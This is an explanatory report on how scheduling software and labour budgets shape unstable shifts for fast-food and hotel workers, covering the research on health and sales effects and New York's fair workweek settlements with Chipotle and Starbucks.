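Commercial programs add more limits and aims. Workday's *Concept*, a page in its administrator guide, separates limits that a schedule must meet, such as workers' availability and rest between shifts, from aims that it can trade off, such as labour cost and workers' preferred days. Each aim has a weight from 0 to 100. Workday also ranks the aims itself, with preferred days and times last, three places below labour cost. Kronos' *Set up a schedule generation strategy* recommends giving workers' preferences at most a tenth of the weight given to overstaffing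 or understaffing, whichever weight is lower.

### Why short shifts pay

Suppose a restaurant is open from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. and pays $15 an hour. It correctly forecasts that it will need five workers between noon and 2 p.m. and two the rest of the time. The cheapest schedule that covers every hour depends on the shortest shift the company allows.

| Shortest shift allowed | Paid hours | Wages for the day | Average pay per worker |
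|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 40 | $600 | $120 |
| 6 hours | 30 | $450 | $90 |
| 4 hours | 24 | $360 | $72 |
| 2 hours | 22 | $330 | $66 |

Every version of the schedule uses five workers. With a four-hour minimum shift, two work from 10 to 2, two from noon to 6 and one from noon to 4. With a two-hour minimum, a worker comes in only for lunch and earns $30 before travel costs.

A more elaborate model in *Staff Scheduling for Demand-Responsive Services* (2024) shows the same pressure. Its limits on shifts kept the schedule from reaching the midweek peak in ideal staffing, and relaxing them brought the schedule closer to the ideal. Fast food has sharp peaks, so short shifts bring a large benefit. But a company can forbid them by raising the minimum shift length, which both Workday and Kronos treat as a hard limit. In the example, ruling out two-hour shifts would cost the restaurant $30 a day.

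### A busy Friday or a quiet one

If next Friday's lunch is equally likely to bring 80 or 120 orders an hour and one worker can handle 20, the restaurant will need either four workers or six. A program that plans for the average of 100 orders will schedule five, which is one too many or one too few. *A two-stage stochastic programming approach to employee scheduling in retail outlets*, which used data from a Swiss retailer, instead plans for several possible levels of demand at once.

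The restaurant would probably want six workers. On a busy Friday the two extra workers let it serve 40 more orders an hour, or 160 over a four-hour shift. If it keeps $5 of each $10 order after food and franchise fees, the extra orders bring in $800, which averages $400 over busy and quiet Fridays. The two workers' wages are $120, so scheduling six would make sense even if the restaurant had to pay all of them on quiet days.

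If the employer is allowed to send two workers home when they arrive, it saves 2 workers × 4 hours × $15 = $120 on each quiet Friday, or $60 a Friday on average. Each worker planned on earning $60 but has an even chance of earning nothing, perhaps after paying for a bus and childcare. Customers get the same service either way, so the employer's saving comes entirely from the workers' lost pay.

An on-call shift produces the same saving without the wasted journey. The two workers keep Friday free and find out that morning whether to come in, so they can't easily take other work. Since *c* covers only the hours people work, the formula assigns no cost to the time they keep free, and it will favour an on-call shift over a firm one whenever the restaurant might not need the worker. Gap, the clothing chain, used such shifts in its American stores until October 2015, according to *Stable Scheduling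 Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018).

The saving from on-call shifts would disappear if the restaurant had to pay each worker $30 for being on call, or the full $60 for a cancelled shift. Paying half the wages for a cancelled shift would halve the saving. Some cities and states require predictability pay, which is extra pay for late schedule changes, and this reduces the saving in the same way.

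### Late changes, and closing then opening

Late schedule changes have a similar cause. Forecasts usually improve as the day gets closer, and rerunning the software with the newer numbers often produces a cheaper schedule. Unless the company adds a penalty for changing the posted schedule, the software will move someone's Thursday shift to Tuesday even if that saves only a dollar.

Managers also change posted schedules without software. In *Call to Duty*, Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou studied 25 restaurants in a casual-dining chain that posted shifts a week ahead. Yu explains in Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws* that managers then added shifts, mostly with two days' notice, and asked servers to stay longer on the day of a shift. The added shifts averaged six hours, and the same-day extensions averaged two and a half. Managers also cancelled shifts.

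A worker who closes at 11 p.m. and opens at 5 a.m. has six hours to get home, sleep and come back. The formula doesn't penalize this, because the wages are the same whoever opens. If a program randomly picked two people to close and, separately, two to open from ten equally suitable workers, at least one person would do both on 38% of nights, even though avoiding it would add nothing to wages. Real programs don't choose at random, but without a rest rule, the formula doesn't favor schedules that avoid these back-to-back shifts.

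A rest rule is easy to write. For each employee *i*, and any closing shift *s* and opening shift *r* that are too close together, the company adds *xᵢₛ* + *xᵢᵣ* ≤ 1, so nobody can have both. A program that only minimises cost will not add this rule by itself, because a new limit can never make the cheapest schedule cheaper. Workday always enforces a minimum rest period. According to Kronos' *Configure schedule rule sets*, the schedule generator always obeys the rule on time between shifts unless the company has set it to "Not Considered".

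According to the same Kronos page, the generator must not exceed a worker's maximum weekly hours but may schedule fewer than the minimum. The maximum helps the employer avoid overtime, while the minimum would protect the worker's income.

Companies can also set the software to favor steadier schedules. Workday's consistency setting copies shifts from one week to the next and, at any value above zero, outweighs every other adjustable goal. The Kronos "Stable Schedule" setting is narrower, since it rewards consistent start times only between one set of days off and the next. Companies can set either to zero. When a schedule leaves too many gaps, Workday's *Troubleshooting* suggests lowering the cost-saving or consistency setting.

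### The budget and the manager

The labour budget is separate from the forecast. If the forecast calls for 600 hours next week at $15 an hour, those hours cost $9,000. If headquarters allows only $8,400, 40 hours have to be cut. Under Infor's *Maximum Schedule Budget rule*, the program assigns fewer shifts when the budget is too small to cover the staffing need. Another Infor setting spends the whole budget even when the restaurant doesn't need the hours. A worker who gets too few hours may therefore blame the scheduling software when the cause is the budget someone entered.

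Headquarters also causes changes to schedules that no sales forecast would predict. Williams and colleagues found that week-to-week changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in paid hours at Gap. Store managers blamed inaccurate shipment information, last-minute changes to promotions and visits by senior staff. Some of the other 70% came from workers who were ill or couldn't make a shift. Restaurants may also differ from clothing shops, though they too run promotions. Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* describes a later study that also traced predictability to head-office decisions on budgets, sales and shipments.

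According to Kronos' *Overview of Schedule Generator*, the program is meant to help the scheduling manager, "not replace the manager", and a company can stop it from overwriting shifts entered by hand. In Workday, managers can adjust sliders for cost, coverage and consistency before generating a schedule. The posted schedule reflects the forecast, the labour standard, the budget, the settings and the manager's edits, but workers see only the schedule itself.

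### What machine learning adds

Current restaurant products use machine learning mainly to forecast better and more often. Fourth's *AI labor forecasting software for restaurants* offers sales forecasts in 15-minute blocks and schedules that change with real-time demand. Crunchtime forecasts with AI, schedules automatically, shows managers labour costs during the shift, and reminds them when workers should take breaks or clock out. Kronos can use machine learning to forecast the day's total, the pattern within the day, or both.

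These features improve the formula's estimate of *n*, the number of workers needed. The company still chooses the penalty and the limits. How a better forecast affects workers depends on when it arrives. If the restaurant knew two weeks ahead that Friday would be quiet, it would schedule four people and save its $60 on average without sending anyone home. The other two would still lose the pay, but could look for work elsewhere. If the forecast becomes reliable only that morning, it mostly helps the manager decide sooner whom to send home.

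*An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* describes a system in which a language model writes the optimisation problem. In principle, this could let managers set the limits on a schedule by asking in plain words, for example, that nobody close and then open the next morning. The system would then add the constraint.

### Room lists for hotel housekeepers

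Once housekeepers arrive, hotels also have to decide who cleans which rooms and in what order. Housekeepers used to get a paper list and choose their own route. HotSOS Housekeeping, an app from the travel-technology company Amadeus, ranks rooms using guest checkouts, early check-in requests and VIP status, according to Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*.

The main aim of a hotel housekeeping app is to get particular rooms ready quickly. *Working Together* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 60 staff at a unionised West Coast hotel that uses one such app, given the pseudonym UpKeep. An app like this may put a VIP's room first wherever it is in the building. If its ranking counts a guest's wait but not walking distance, it can send a housekeeper across several floors to free a room a few minutes sooner. Shift-scheduling software has the same problem when it gives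 no weight to workers' sleep.

Elsa Roldan, a housekeeper on the Las Vegas Strip, told Proof News that she sometimes spent 20 minutes crossing the hotel with a heavy cart. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) found that even one room a little farther away took a toll on some housekeepers at Marriott Downtown in Philadelphia. Amadeus told the paper that each hotel can adapt the app to its needs.

Time spent walking makes the quota harder to meet. Luz Nuñez, who works at a resort near Palm Springs, has to earn 420 credits a day, with each credit worth roughly a minute of cleaning. At 30 minutes a room, that is 14 rooms, the same number that housekeepers clean at the hotel Spektor and colleagues visited. Two 20-minute trips would use up almost a tenth of that day. At the West Coast hotel, the union contract gives extra credit for travel between floors, checkouts and very dirty rooms. Nuñez said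 her app doesn't account for how dirty a room is. When a guest doesn't want service, it assigns her another room, so she can no longer use the spare time to clean more thoroughly.

Another housekeeper at the same resort found the list handy and liked being able to ask for a bedsheet through the app.

Hotels can set up the software to show housekeepers one room at a time, make them follow the order given and hand out new tasks automatically. The West Coast hotel instead gives every room the same priority, and housekeepers press "come back later" until they reach the one they want, a right that their union contract protects. A dispatcher who knows everyone's section assigns extra rooms by hand. Assigning rooms this way takes longer, and some housekeepers complained of slow responses.

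In Las Vegas, a three-year dispute over HotSOS ended in late 2022, when major hotels on the Strip agreed to use a feature that mostly keeps housekeepers near their stations and to let them choose the order in which they clean their rooms. The union had argued that sending people across the building also made the hotels less efficient, so the hotels may have given up less than it seems.

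## What unstable schedules do to workers and sales

Workers with unpredictable schedules sleep worse and are more often distressed than other workers in similar jobs. The schedules almost certainly cause some of that harm, and they may also reduce employers' sales. Hardly anyone has studied how much of this comes from scheduling software.

### What workers report

Most of the evidence on workers comes from the Shift Project, a research group led from Harvard and Berkeley that has surveyed hourly workers at large American shops and restaurants since 2016. Its best-known study, *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (Schneider and Harknett, 2019), analysed answers from 27,792 workers at 80 big chains. The Shift Project (2026) published newer figures in July. The most detailed study of fast food alone is *Unpredictable and Unstable* (Bruey, Soto and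 colleagues, 2026), which used answers from 356 workers in Los Angeles County.

| Share of workers reporting | 80 chains, 2016–17 | Newest figures, 2026 | Los Angeles fast food, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than two weeks' notice of their schedule | About two-thirds | – | 59% |
| An on-call shift in the past month | 26% | – | 40% |
| A cancelled shift in the past month | 14% | 15% | 27% |
| A late change to a shift in the past month | – | 63% | 70% |
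| Closing and then opening in the past month | 50% | 42% | 50% |

Two weeks' notice of work schedules is normal in most other jobs. The National Women's Law Center (2025), which campaigns for scheduling laws, cites a survey in which only 27% of all American employees got less.

The Los Angeles workers worked an average of 13 more hours in their busiest week of the past month than in their quietest. At California's minimum wage for large fast-food chains, $20 an hour since 2024, that is a difference of $260 in a week's pay. About a third of the workers doubted that they could find $400 for an emergency.

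Schneider and Harknett also compared workers whose employer had cancelled a shift in the past month with workers whose employer had not. After adjusting for wages, household income, usual hours, age, education and other factors, they found that 64% of the first group were at least moderately distressed, against 43% of the second. Poor or fair sleep (82% against 72%) and unhappiness (43% against 26%) were also more common in the first group. The patterns were similar for on-call shifts and for closing shifts followed by opening shifts.

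In an earlier working paper with the same title, Schneider and Harknett (2018) examined why unstable schedules are linked to distress. Money troubles, such as an unsteady income, accounted for 42% of the link, and conflict between work and family life accounted for 76%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the problems overlap. For example, a parent who loses a shift after booking a babysitter has both problems.

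According to the working paper's models, ending on-call shifts would cut distress among the workers who have them by 15 percentage points, while a $4 raise from the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would cut it by only two. But this prediction assumes that on-call shifts cause the whole difference in distress between workers who have them and workers who don't.

### Why the surveys cannot settle it

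Suppose that half the workers at a chain are having problems at home, and that 70% of them are distressed, compared with 30% of their colleagues. They also turn up late more often, so managers give on-call shifts to 40% of them and to only 10% of the others. Then 62% of on-call workers would be distressed, compared with 46% of everyone else. That 16-point gap is about the same as the real one, even though on-call shifts caused none of the distress.

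The numbers in this example are extreme, and a milder version would explain only part of the gap. Schneider and Harknett call their estimates "not causal" and raise the same possibility, that managers may use schedules to reward some workers and punish others. They ruled out a related problem, that unhappy people end up at bad employers, because the results held when they compared workers within the same company. But they surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether the distress or the bad schedule came first.

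Recruiting through Facebook is another weakness. The advertisements appeared about five million times and yielded 27,792 usable answers. People who have just lost a shift may be more likely than others to click on an advertisement for a study of work and family. The researchers checked their sample against retail workers in a long-running government survey. The share with no control over their schedules was almost the same, at 50% and 49%. Weekly hours varied more in the Shift data, at 35% against 24%, which may mean that the Facebook sample exaggerates the variation, though the two surveys also covered different years and employers.

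### Thirty days of diaries

A diary study avoids some of these problems by comparing the same person on different days. Ananat and Gassman-Pines (2021), in *Work Schedule Unpredictability*, asked 92 hourly workers with children aged two to seven to fill in a short survey every day for 30 days. The parents returned 2,221 daily reports, about 80% of those possible. They had an unexpected schedule change on 13.3% of days, or roughly four days a month, and 87% had at least one.

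The same parents reported worse moods and worse sleep on days when their schedules changed than on other days. A problem at home that lasted all month could not explain the difference, because it would affect both kinds of day, but something that happened on the day itself could. For example, if two colleagues call in sick, the manager may ask a parent to stay late, and the parent may be in a bad mood mainly because the shift was exhausting, not because the schedule changed.

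Better evidence comes from Emeryville, a small city in California that passed a Fair Workweek law requiring larger retail and food employers to give advance notice of schedules and pay extra for late changes. Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley, in *The Effects of the Emeryville Fair Workweek Ordinance on the Daily Lives*, collected 6,059 daily reports from working parents before and after the law took effect. At the start, 58% of the parents worked for businesses the law covered, and the rest did similar jobs at businesses too small for it to apply.

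Schedules became more predictable at the covered businesses than at the others, and the parents there had significantly less trouble sleeping. They worked fewer but longer days, so their total hours hardly changed. Because the law changed schedules regardless of how workers felt, this is much stronger evidence of cause than the surveys, though it covers only parents of young children in one small city. A larger diary study of about 1,000 workers began in autumn 2019, but its focus shifted to job losses and hunger because of the pandemic, according to the Duke Center for Child and Family Policy.

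A study by Quinn, Perez and Schneider, summarised in the Shift Project's May 2026 newsletter, found that children of parents with unstable schedules had a higher risk of wheezing and emergency asthma visits. A parent who closes the restaurant at 11 p.m. can't easily check that a child has used an inhaler. This is again a correlation, and poorer housing could contribute to both the asthma and the need to take a job with bad hours.

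### Restaurant servers who stay late

Unstable schedules hurt employers too if tired or resentful staff sell less. *Call to Duty*, the casual-dining study by Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou, also matched servers' schedules to 1,444,044 customer transactions over nine months to measure how added shifts and same-day extensions affected their sales.

When managers asked servers to stay on with no notice, their tables' bills fell by 4.4% on average, according to INFORMS's *New Research Shows Unpredictable Work Schedules Impact Restaurant Revenue* (2021). The servers put less effort into suggesting extra or more expensive dishes. The researchers found a large difference between short notice and no notice, so managers have good reason to ask as soon as they expect a busy shift.

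A restaurant can still gain sales by asking a server to stay late. If the server would normally sell $500 of food during a two-and-a-half-hour extension, a 4.4% drop costs the restaurant $22 in sales, far less than it would lose by turning those tables away. The drop is a stronger argument against deliberately understaffing shifts and filling the gaps on the day.

The study was observational. Managers ask servers to stay when a restaurant is unexpectedly full, and a server with too many tables has less time to recommend a dessert. The 4.4% figure therefore depends on how well the analysis separated the effect of the late request from that of the rush. It probably doesn't carry over directly to fast food either. A server in a casual-dining restaurant earns tips and talks to the customer several times, while a drive-through cashier has perhaps a minute. Where an automated order taker suggests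 the extras, a worker's tiredness would not reduce them, though it might still lead to packing mistakes.

### The Gap experiment

The only randomised experiment on steadier schedules took place in 28 Gap clothes shops around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Williams and colleagues chose 19 stores at random to change their practices and used the other nine as the comparison. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* describes how the 19 stores fixed the start and end times of shifts and gave staff the same shifts from week to week, among other changes.

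Sales rose by 3.3% and labour use fell by 1.8% relative to the comparison stores, together raising productivity by 5.1%. Bauld (2018) reported an earlier announcement of the results, which gave a 7% rise in median sales. The 3.3% figure comes from the later journal article and is safer to use. It is an average over all 19 stores, including any whose managers only partly adopted the new practices.

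Random assignment rules out the possibility that better-run stores chose better schedules. But with only nine comparison stores, luck could still have affected the result. If sales at one of them had fallen by 10% for an unrelated reason, the comparison group's average would have dropped by 1.1 percentage points, a third of the effect.

The Gap experiment's sales results may not apply to fast food. A clothing store assistant who knows the stock can find another size or suggest a shirt to go with the trousers, and a regular shift gives people time to learn the stock. Most fast-food customers know what they want before they reach the speaker. A steady crew might help a restaurant in other ways, such as fewer wrong orders or a faster lunch, but the experiment did not measure those. It also can't show the value of ending on-call shifts, because Gap had stopped using them a month before the experiment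 began.

Even a much smaller effect than Gap's would interest a franchisee. The McDonald's in the company's model accounts has $3.4 million in annual sales, so a 3.3% rise like Gap's would bring in $112,000, and the owner would keep about $64,000 of it after paying for food, rent and royalty. A quarter of that rise would leave the owner about $16,000 a year, before any cost of making the schedule steadier.

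The result is less clearly a win for workers than for employers, though the Washington Center calls it a win for both. Part of the gain came from using less labour, which the researchers put down to greater effort and less lateness. Of the Los Angeles fast-food workers, 68% wanted more hours than they usually got, so if a restaurant cut its labour by 1.8% to match Gap, some of its crew would lose pay they wanted.

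### Hotel housekeepers

Research on housekeepers who are assigned rooms by an app relies mainly on interviews. Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023) asked unionised housekeepers what they thought of a widely used room-assignment system and how they would redesign it. Their ideas concerned self-efficacy (being able to do the job well by their own judgement), transparency about how the system works, and workload.

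Housekeepers at Marriott Downtown in Philadelphia told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2018 that the app often sent them to occupied rooms much later in the day. Guests who had seen them cleaning on their floor since morning asked why their rooms had been skipped, and some complained to management. The app usually showed only a few rooms at a time, so the housekeepers couldn't tell guests when their rooms would be cleaned. A Las Vegas housekeeper told Proof News that taking directions from the device was like being a robot.

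Most of the public arguments for the apps come from the companies that make them. On the website of IxDA, an association of interaction designers, the makers of ALICE Housekeeping describe supervisors walking the corridors to find housekeepers and tell them about changes, while the front desk calls them on a crackly radio. That is a real problem, but an app could solve it by passing on messages, without dictating the order in which housekeepers clean rooms.

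The agreements that ended the Las Vegas dispute over HotSOS also gave housekeepers some say over which rooms they clean. According to Marketplace, a housekeeper who sees a vacant room that isn't on the list can now clean it.

Most of these accounts come from unionised hotels. Housekeepers elsewhere may be worse off, since no contract limits the work the app can assign them. But a union in a dispute has reason to introduce reporters to its unhappiest members. The Russell Sage Foundation, which has funded a national survey of housekeepers, says research on how these systems affect their jobs is limited.

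### Is the software to blame?

Unstable hours are much older than scheduling software. Foremen on the New York docks picked each day's crew from the men who turned up that morning, until New York and New Jersey outlawed the practice in 1953. Managers in the casual-dining study made many of the changes to posted schedules themselves.

The Shift Project's figures don't show schedules getting worse either. Between 2016–17 and the 2026 figures, while forecasting software improved a great deal, the share of workers with a cancelled shift barely changed (14% to 15%), and the share who worked a closing shift and then an opening shift fell from 50% to 42%. This is only weak evidence against the idea that better software steadily makes schedules worse, because several cities passed scheduling laws in those years and the surveys may not have covered the same mix of employers.

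Before Emeryville's fair workweek law, parents working at larger businesses had more schedule changes than those at smaller ones, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research shows fair workweek laws ensure workers have more predictable schedules*. Larger businesses are probably more likely to use scheduling software, which may have contributed to the changes. But they also have tighter labour budgets set by a distant head office and more staff to move around, so the software may have had little to do with it.

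A researcher would have to compare similar restaurants with and without the software to tell these explanations apart. A chain that introduces a scheduling program region by region could supply the data at little cost by recording cancelled shifts and late schedule changes for a few months before and after each region switches. No chain appears to have published such a comparison.

The nearest evidence is about software that tracks how fast people work. In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, Schneider said that such tracking makes older service workers less satisfied and more likely to plan to look for another job, especially when employers penalize slow work. When employers reward fast work, tracking has the opposite effect.

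Scheduling software is probably similar. It can produce steady weeks if a company gives steadiness enough weight, and a manager working by hand can produce terrible ones. But the software plausibly makes schedules easier to change. A manager who has to rewrite the schedule by hand and phone six people will tolerate a little waste, and a program that can redo the week in seconds removes that restraint. Nobody seems to have measured how much difference this makes.

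### Workers who want flexible hours

Some workers like hours that vary. Students and parents may want to work around classes or school runs, and some of the Los Angeles workers were part-time by choice. The surveys also count welcome late changes, such as staying two extra hours for the money, so the 63% with a late change overstates how many workers suffered from one.

Workers also differ in how much pay they would give up for stability. Schneider and Harknett's working paper cites Federal Reserve figures showing that half of workers would choose a stable job over a variable one that paid somewhat more, and 40% would do so even if the variable job paid a lot more. The rest may accept changing hours for enough extra pay, which is an argument for extra pay for late changes rather than a ban on them.

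But flexibility helps workers only if they can say no. Only 11% of the Los Angeles workers had a large degree of control over their schedules, and two-thirds felt they had to keep their free time open in case of work. Eight in ten wanted more stable schedules. Even in cities whose laws let workers refuse late schedule changes, many feel pressure to agree, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers and managers experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* (2025).

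CLASP's *Use of Employee Scheduling Software Raises Union Concerns About Seniority, Work Hours* includes the argument that software could give workers more say by letting them choose their own shifts. The employer would still have to decide who chooses first. Unions criticised the department-store chain Macy's for ignoring seniority when its software assigned shifts, but if the longest-serving staff choose first, the newest are likely to get the closing shifts.

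## Starbucks, Chipotle and the scheduling laws

Scheduling software drew wide public attention in America in August 2014, when The New York Times published *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (Kantor, 2014), about Jannette Navarro, a Starbucks barista in San Diego. Navarro was a 22-year-old single mother who earned $9 an hour and had a three-hour commute. Starbucks used Kronos software to schedule its baristas. According to extracts in Mother Jones' *How Software Turns Low-Wage Work Into Constant Chaos* (2014), Navarro rarely learned her hours more than three days before the week began, and then had to find someone to look after her son.

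Starbucks responded within days. It promised to post hours a week ahead and make its software more flexible, Hill (2014) reported in *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm*. Hill also described the shifts that had caused the most outrage, in which Navarro worked late into the night and started again at 4 a.m. Cliff Burrows, who ran the company's American business, said Starbucks would cut back on such shifts, according to RetailWire's *Starbucks moderates 'clopening' practices*.

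Pillar (2015), the editor of a retail-technology magazine, blamed Starbucks rather than the software, arguing that the company had mismanaged the controls in the Kronos program. Pillar had met executives from about half a dozen scheduling companies, who had products to defend, but the point is fair. Starbucks set the notice period itself, which is why it could promise a week's notice so quickly.

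*The Grind* (2015), a Center for Popular Democracy report based on a national survey of Starbucks workers, concluded that the company was not keeping its promises and still put low labour costs ahead of steady hours. The group campaigns for scheduling laws, and unhappy baristas may have been more likely to respond. New York City later reached a similar conclusion about Starbucks stores in the city, using the company's data as well as workers' reports.

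### What New York requires

New York City's Fair Workweek Law for fast food took effect in November 2017, and stricter rules followed in July 2021. The law covers chains with at least 30 outlets nationally, including their franchisees who own only two restaurants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in *Fair Workweek Law in Fast Food* (2023).

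Each worker must receive a written regular schedule, and a schedule for each week at least 14 days before that week starts. The employer can't cut regular hours by more than 15% without the worker's agreement, a disciplinary reason or a genuine economic reason. Workers may refuse extra hours, and if they accept, they must do so in writing. The employer must offer available shifts to current staff before hiring anyone new.

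A worker who closes the restaurant must have 11 hours off before opening it. Anyone who agrees in writing to a shorter gap gets $100. Late changes to a schedule also cost the employer a fixed sum for each change:

| Notice before the first day of the work week | Hours added | Shift moved, same hours | Hours cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 14 days | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Less than 7 days | $15 | $15 | $45 |
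| Less than 24 hours | $15 | $15 | $75 |

The law counts notice back from the start of the week, not the start of the shift. If the week begins on Monday, cancelling a Thursday shift costs $75 whether the manager tells the worker on Sunday or on Thursday morning. This gives employers a strong reason to settle the schedule two weeks ahead, but no financial reason to warn workers early once the week is under way.

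If a scheduling app asks for volunteers to work more or fewer hours, the city treats the result as the employer's change, and the employer must pay for it. The same is true when a manager asks who would like to go home on a slow day. The worker who volunteers to leave gets $75, unless the employer pays for the whole shift anyway. The employer owes nothing if the worker asks to leave first, or if workers voluntarily swap shifts.

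Nation's Restaurant News lists San Francisco, Seattle and Oregon as other places with similar laws, and *Starbucks Agrees to Largest Worker-Protection Settlement in NYC History* (Cardman, 2025) adds Chicago and Los Angeles.

| Place | Reach of the law |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | City, and the first large American one to pass such a law |
| Emeryville, California | City, for larger retail and food employers |
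| Seattle | City, since July 2017 |
| Oregon | Whole state |
| Chicago | City |
| Los Angeles | City |

### How extra pay changes the cheapest schedule

In the earlier example, a restaurant was equally likely to need four or six workers on a Friday and saved $60 on average by sending two home on quiet days. A law requiring half pay for the cancelled hours would cut the saving to $30.

New York instead sets fixed premiums. Each of those cancelled shifts was worth $60 in wages, and cancelling one on the day of the shift costs $75, so the restaurant would do better to keep the worker. But an eight-hour shift is worth $120, so sending the worker home on arrival still saves $45. At $15 an hour, the fixed premium removes the incentive to cancel shifts of up to five hours and only weakens it for longer ones.

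Because the premium for adding a shift late is only $15, the restaurant could schedule four people and call in two more when Friday turns out to be busy. Compared with paying six people every week, this saves $120 in wages on quiet Fridays and costs $30 in premiums on busy ones, so it saves $45 on average. But workers can now refuse shifts added late, and in the earlier example each missing worker on a busy Friday cost the restaurant $400 in sales after food and fees. If more than about one in seven of the people it calls refuse, and nobody else will come, the restaurant does better to schedule all six from the start.

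The right to refuse added work matters as much as the extra pay for accepting it. If staff feel unable to say no, a restaurant can post a schedule with too few workers and fill the gaps for $15 each time.

These sums also change what scheduling software should do. It should not move someone's shift from Thursday to Tuesday to save a dollar when the move costs at least $10. It should almost never give one person both the closing shift and the next opening shift if somebody else can open, because the pair now costs an extra $100. Unless the company enters these amounts as costs in the program, the software will keep producing the same schedules and the company will owe the extra pay.

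### Chipotle

The city alleged that Chipotle's payroll office tried to avoid giving workers premium pay. DCWP's *First Amended Fair Workweek and Paid Safe/Sick Time Petition* (2021) alleges about 599,693 violations between November 2017 and September 2019. It says these affected about 6,500 workers, who each suffered an average of 3.4 violations a week, and that Chipotle owed them $151 million.

According to the city, the largest group of violations, about 232,000, involved adding hours without written consent. Chipotle also gave late notice of a week's schedule about 158,000 times, failed some 130,000 times to offer shifts to current staff before new staff, and made nearly 74,000 late changes without the required extra pay. The city counted only about 2,500 violations of the rules on working a closing shift and then the next opening shift, the practice that had caused the outcry over Starbucks.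 The city estimated these figures for all 80 to 90 of the chain's restaurants there from a smaller sample, and it never had to prove them at trial.

After employees had worked extra time, Chipotle managers had them sign a form saying that the change was voluntary and that they gave up the premium. Payroll staff in Columbus, Ohio, told managers each week which changes needed a form. But under the law, workers can't give up the premium, even if they agree to the change. When managers revised a schedule they had already posted, the payroll office didn't count the revision as a change, so Chipotle paid no premium.

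Software plays only a small part in the city's account. Chipotle printed its schedules from Menulink, a scheduling program made by NCR, and each printout carried the date and time. The company destroyed the printouts soon after each week ended, although the city had told it three times that it had to keep them. It then said it could not recover the dates from Menulink, but the city did not believe this. Hundreds of photographs that workers had taken of the posted schedules supplied some of the missing information.

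The city did not allege that Menulink caused the violations, and it didn't need to, because the law regulates the schedule regardless of whether a manager or a program decided to change it. This makes the law easier to enforce, but it also means the case provides little evidence about how Chipotle's software chose shifts.

The two sides settled in August 2022. Under DCWP's *Consent Order* (2022), Chipotle agreed to pay workers $50 for each week they had worked between November 2017 and April 2022, up to a total of slightly more than $20 million. It also paid the city $1 million. The deal covered claims over sick leave as well as scheduling, and according to the order, no judge had found a violation. *Chipotle is paying $20 million to NYC employees* (Nahmias, 2022) put the number of current and former workers at about 13,000, so the average payment would be about $1,500.

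That is far less than the city first sought, even though it covers a longer period and about twice as many people. Workers who had left the company had to file a claim, and Chipotle kept whatever nobody claimed. However, $50 a week was probably more than the unpaid premiums alone. The city's figures imply about 176,000 weeks of work, counting each worker's weeks separately, and 74,000 unpaid premiums. Even if every premium had been $75, the total would come to only $31 per worker per week. A chain that expected to be caught every time would therefore save money by paying the premiums, but a chain that expected to be caught only half the time might not.

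Chipotle said it was pleased to resolve the matter, according to The Chief, a New York newspaper for public employees. *Chipotle Agrees to Settle NYC Labor Charges* (Shepherd, 2022) reported that the company had also taken steps to comply with the law. Chipotle owns all its restaurants, so it could not say that franchisees had written the schedules.

### Starbucks again

Three years later, the city reached a larger settlement with Starbucks, totaling $38.9 million (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks*, 2025). The investigation began in 2022 with complaints from a few stores and expanded to every Starbucks in the city.

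| | Chipotle, 2022 | Starbucks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the city counted | About 600,000 (to September 2019) | More than 500,000 |
| Workers due money | About 13,000 | More than 15,000 |
| Period the payments cover | November 2017 to April 2022 | July 2021 to July 2024 |
| Payment for each week worked | $50 | $50 for most workers |
| Total for workers | Up to about $20 million | More than $35.5 million |
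| Penalties and costs | $1 million | $3.4 million |

The city found that most Starbucks workers in New York never received a regular schedule, and that the company routinely cut people's hours by more than 15% and refused extra shifts to part-timers who wanted them while it hired new staff. A worker who had been there for a year and a half would get $3,900. *Mayor Adams, DCWP Commissioner Mayuga Announce More Than $2.6 Million*, from the New York City Mayor's Office, describes an earlier case at one Brooklyn store that brought 48 workers a little over $112,000, or about $2,300 each.

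Neither announcement blames scheduling software. The main findings in the larger case concern steady hours and who gets them. The mayor's office does not list closing-then-opening shifts among those findings. Starbucks may have largely kept its 2014 promise to curb such shifts, at least in New York, or the city could have concentrated on violations that affected more people.

Starbucks said it supported the aim of the law but found the rules too complex. According to Fortune (2025), spokeswoman Jaci Anderson called the law "notoriously challenging to manage" and said nearly every retailer in the city had the same trouble. Starbucks' *Navigating NYC's Fair Workweek Law* (2025) gives the example of a worker who normally works 20 hours and calls out for three of them, and says that asking someone else to cover could be a violation.

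Under the city's guidance, the company owes an absent worker nothing, and the person who covers must agree in writing and receive $15. An absence leads to a violation only when the company skips those steps. Starbucks has a stronger argument about the paperwork, since a manager has to record the reason for every change and the city's guide to the rules is 47 pages long. But complexity is a poor explanation for never giving most workers a regular schedule, which is one of the law's simpler requirements.

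Part of the company's remedy is more software. Starbucks says it has upgraded its scheduling tools with a feature called Automated Regular Scheduling and launched a Shift Marketplace, where workers can look for extra hours. It also says nearly 85% of workers in its own survey consistently get the shifts they want. A program that gives everyone the same shifts each week and flags any departure from them would fit New York's law well. Workers and the city's investigators would have to confirm whether Starbucks' new tools do this in practice.

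Enforcement is slow and depends on a few large cases. Restaurant Dive (2025) calculated that the Chipotle and Starbucks settlements made up most of the roughly $90 million the department had won for workers since 2022. Starbucks workers who complained in 2022 could expect their cheques around February 2026, according to LaborPress' *Grinding for Justice*. The city also pursues franchisees. In March 2026 it settled with Salz Management, which runs Dunkin' and Taco Bell restaurants, and the second of two payments is due around January 2027, according to DCWP's *Fast Food Workers*.

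### Seattle, and the case against the laws

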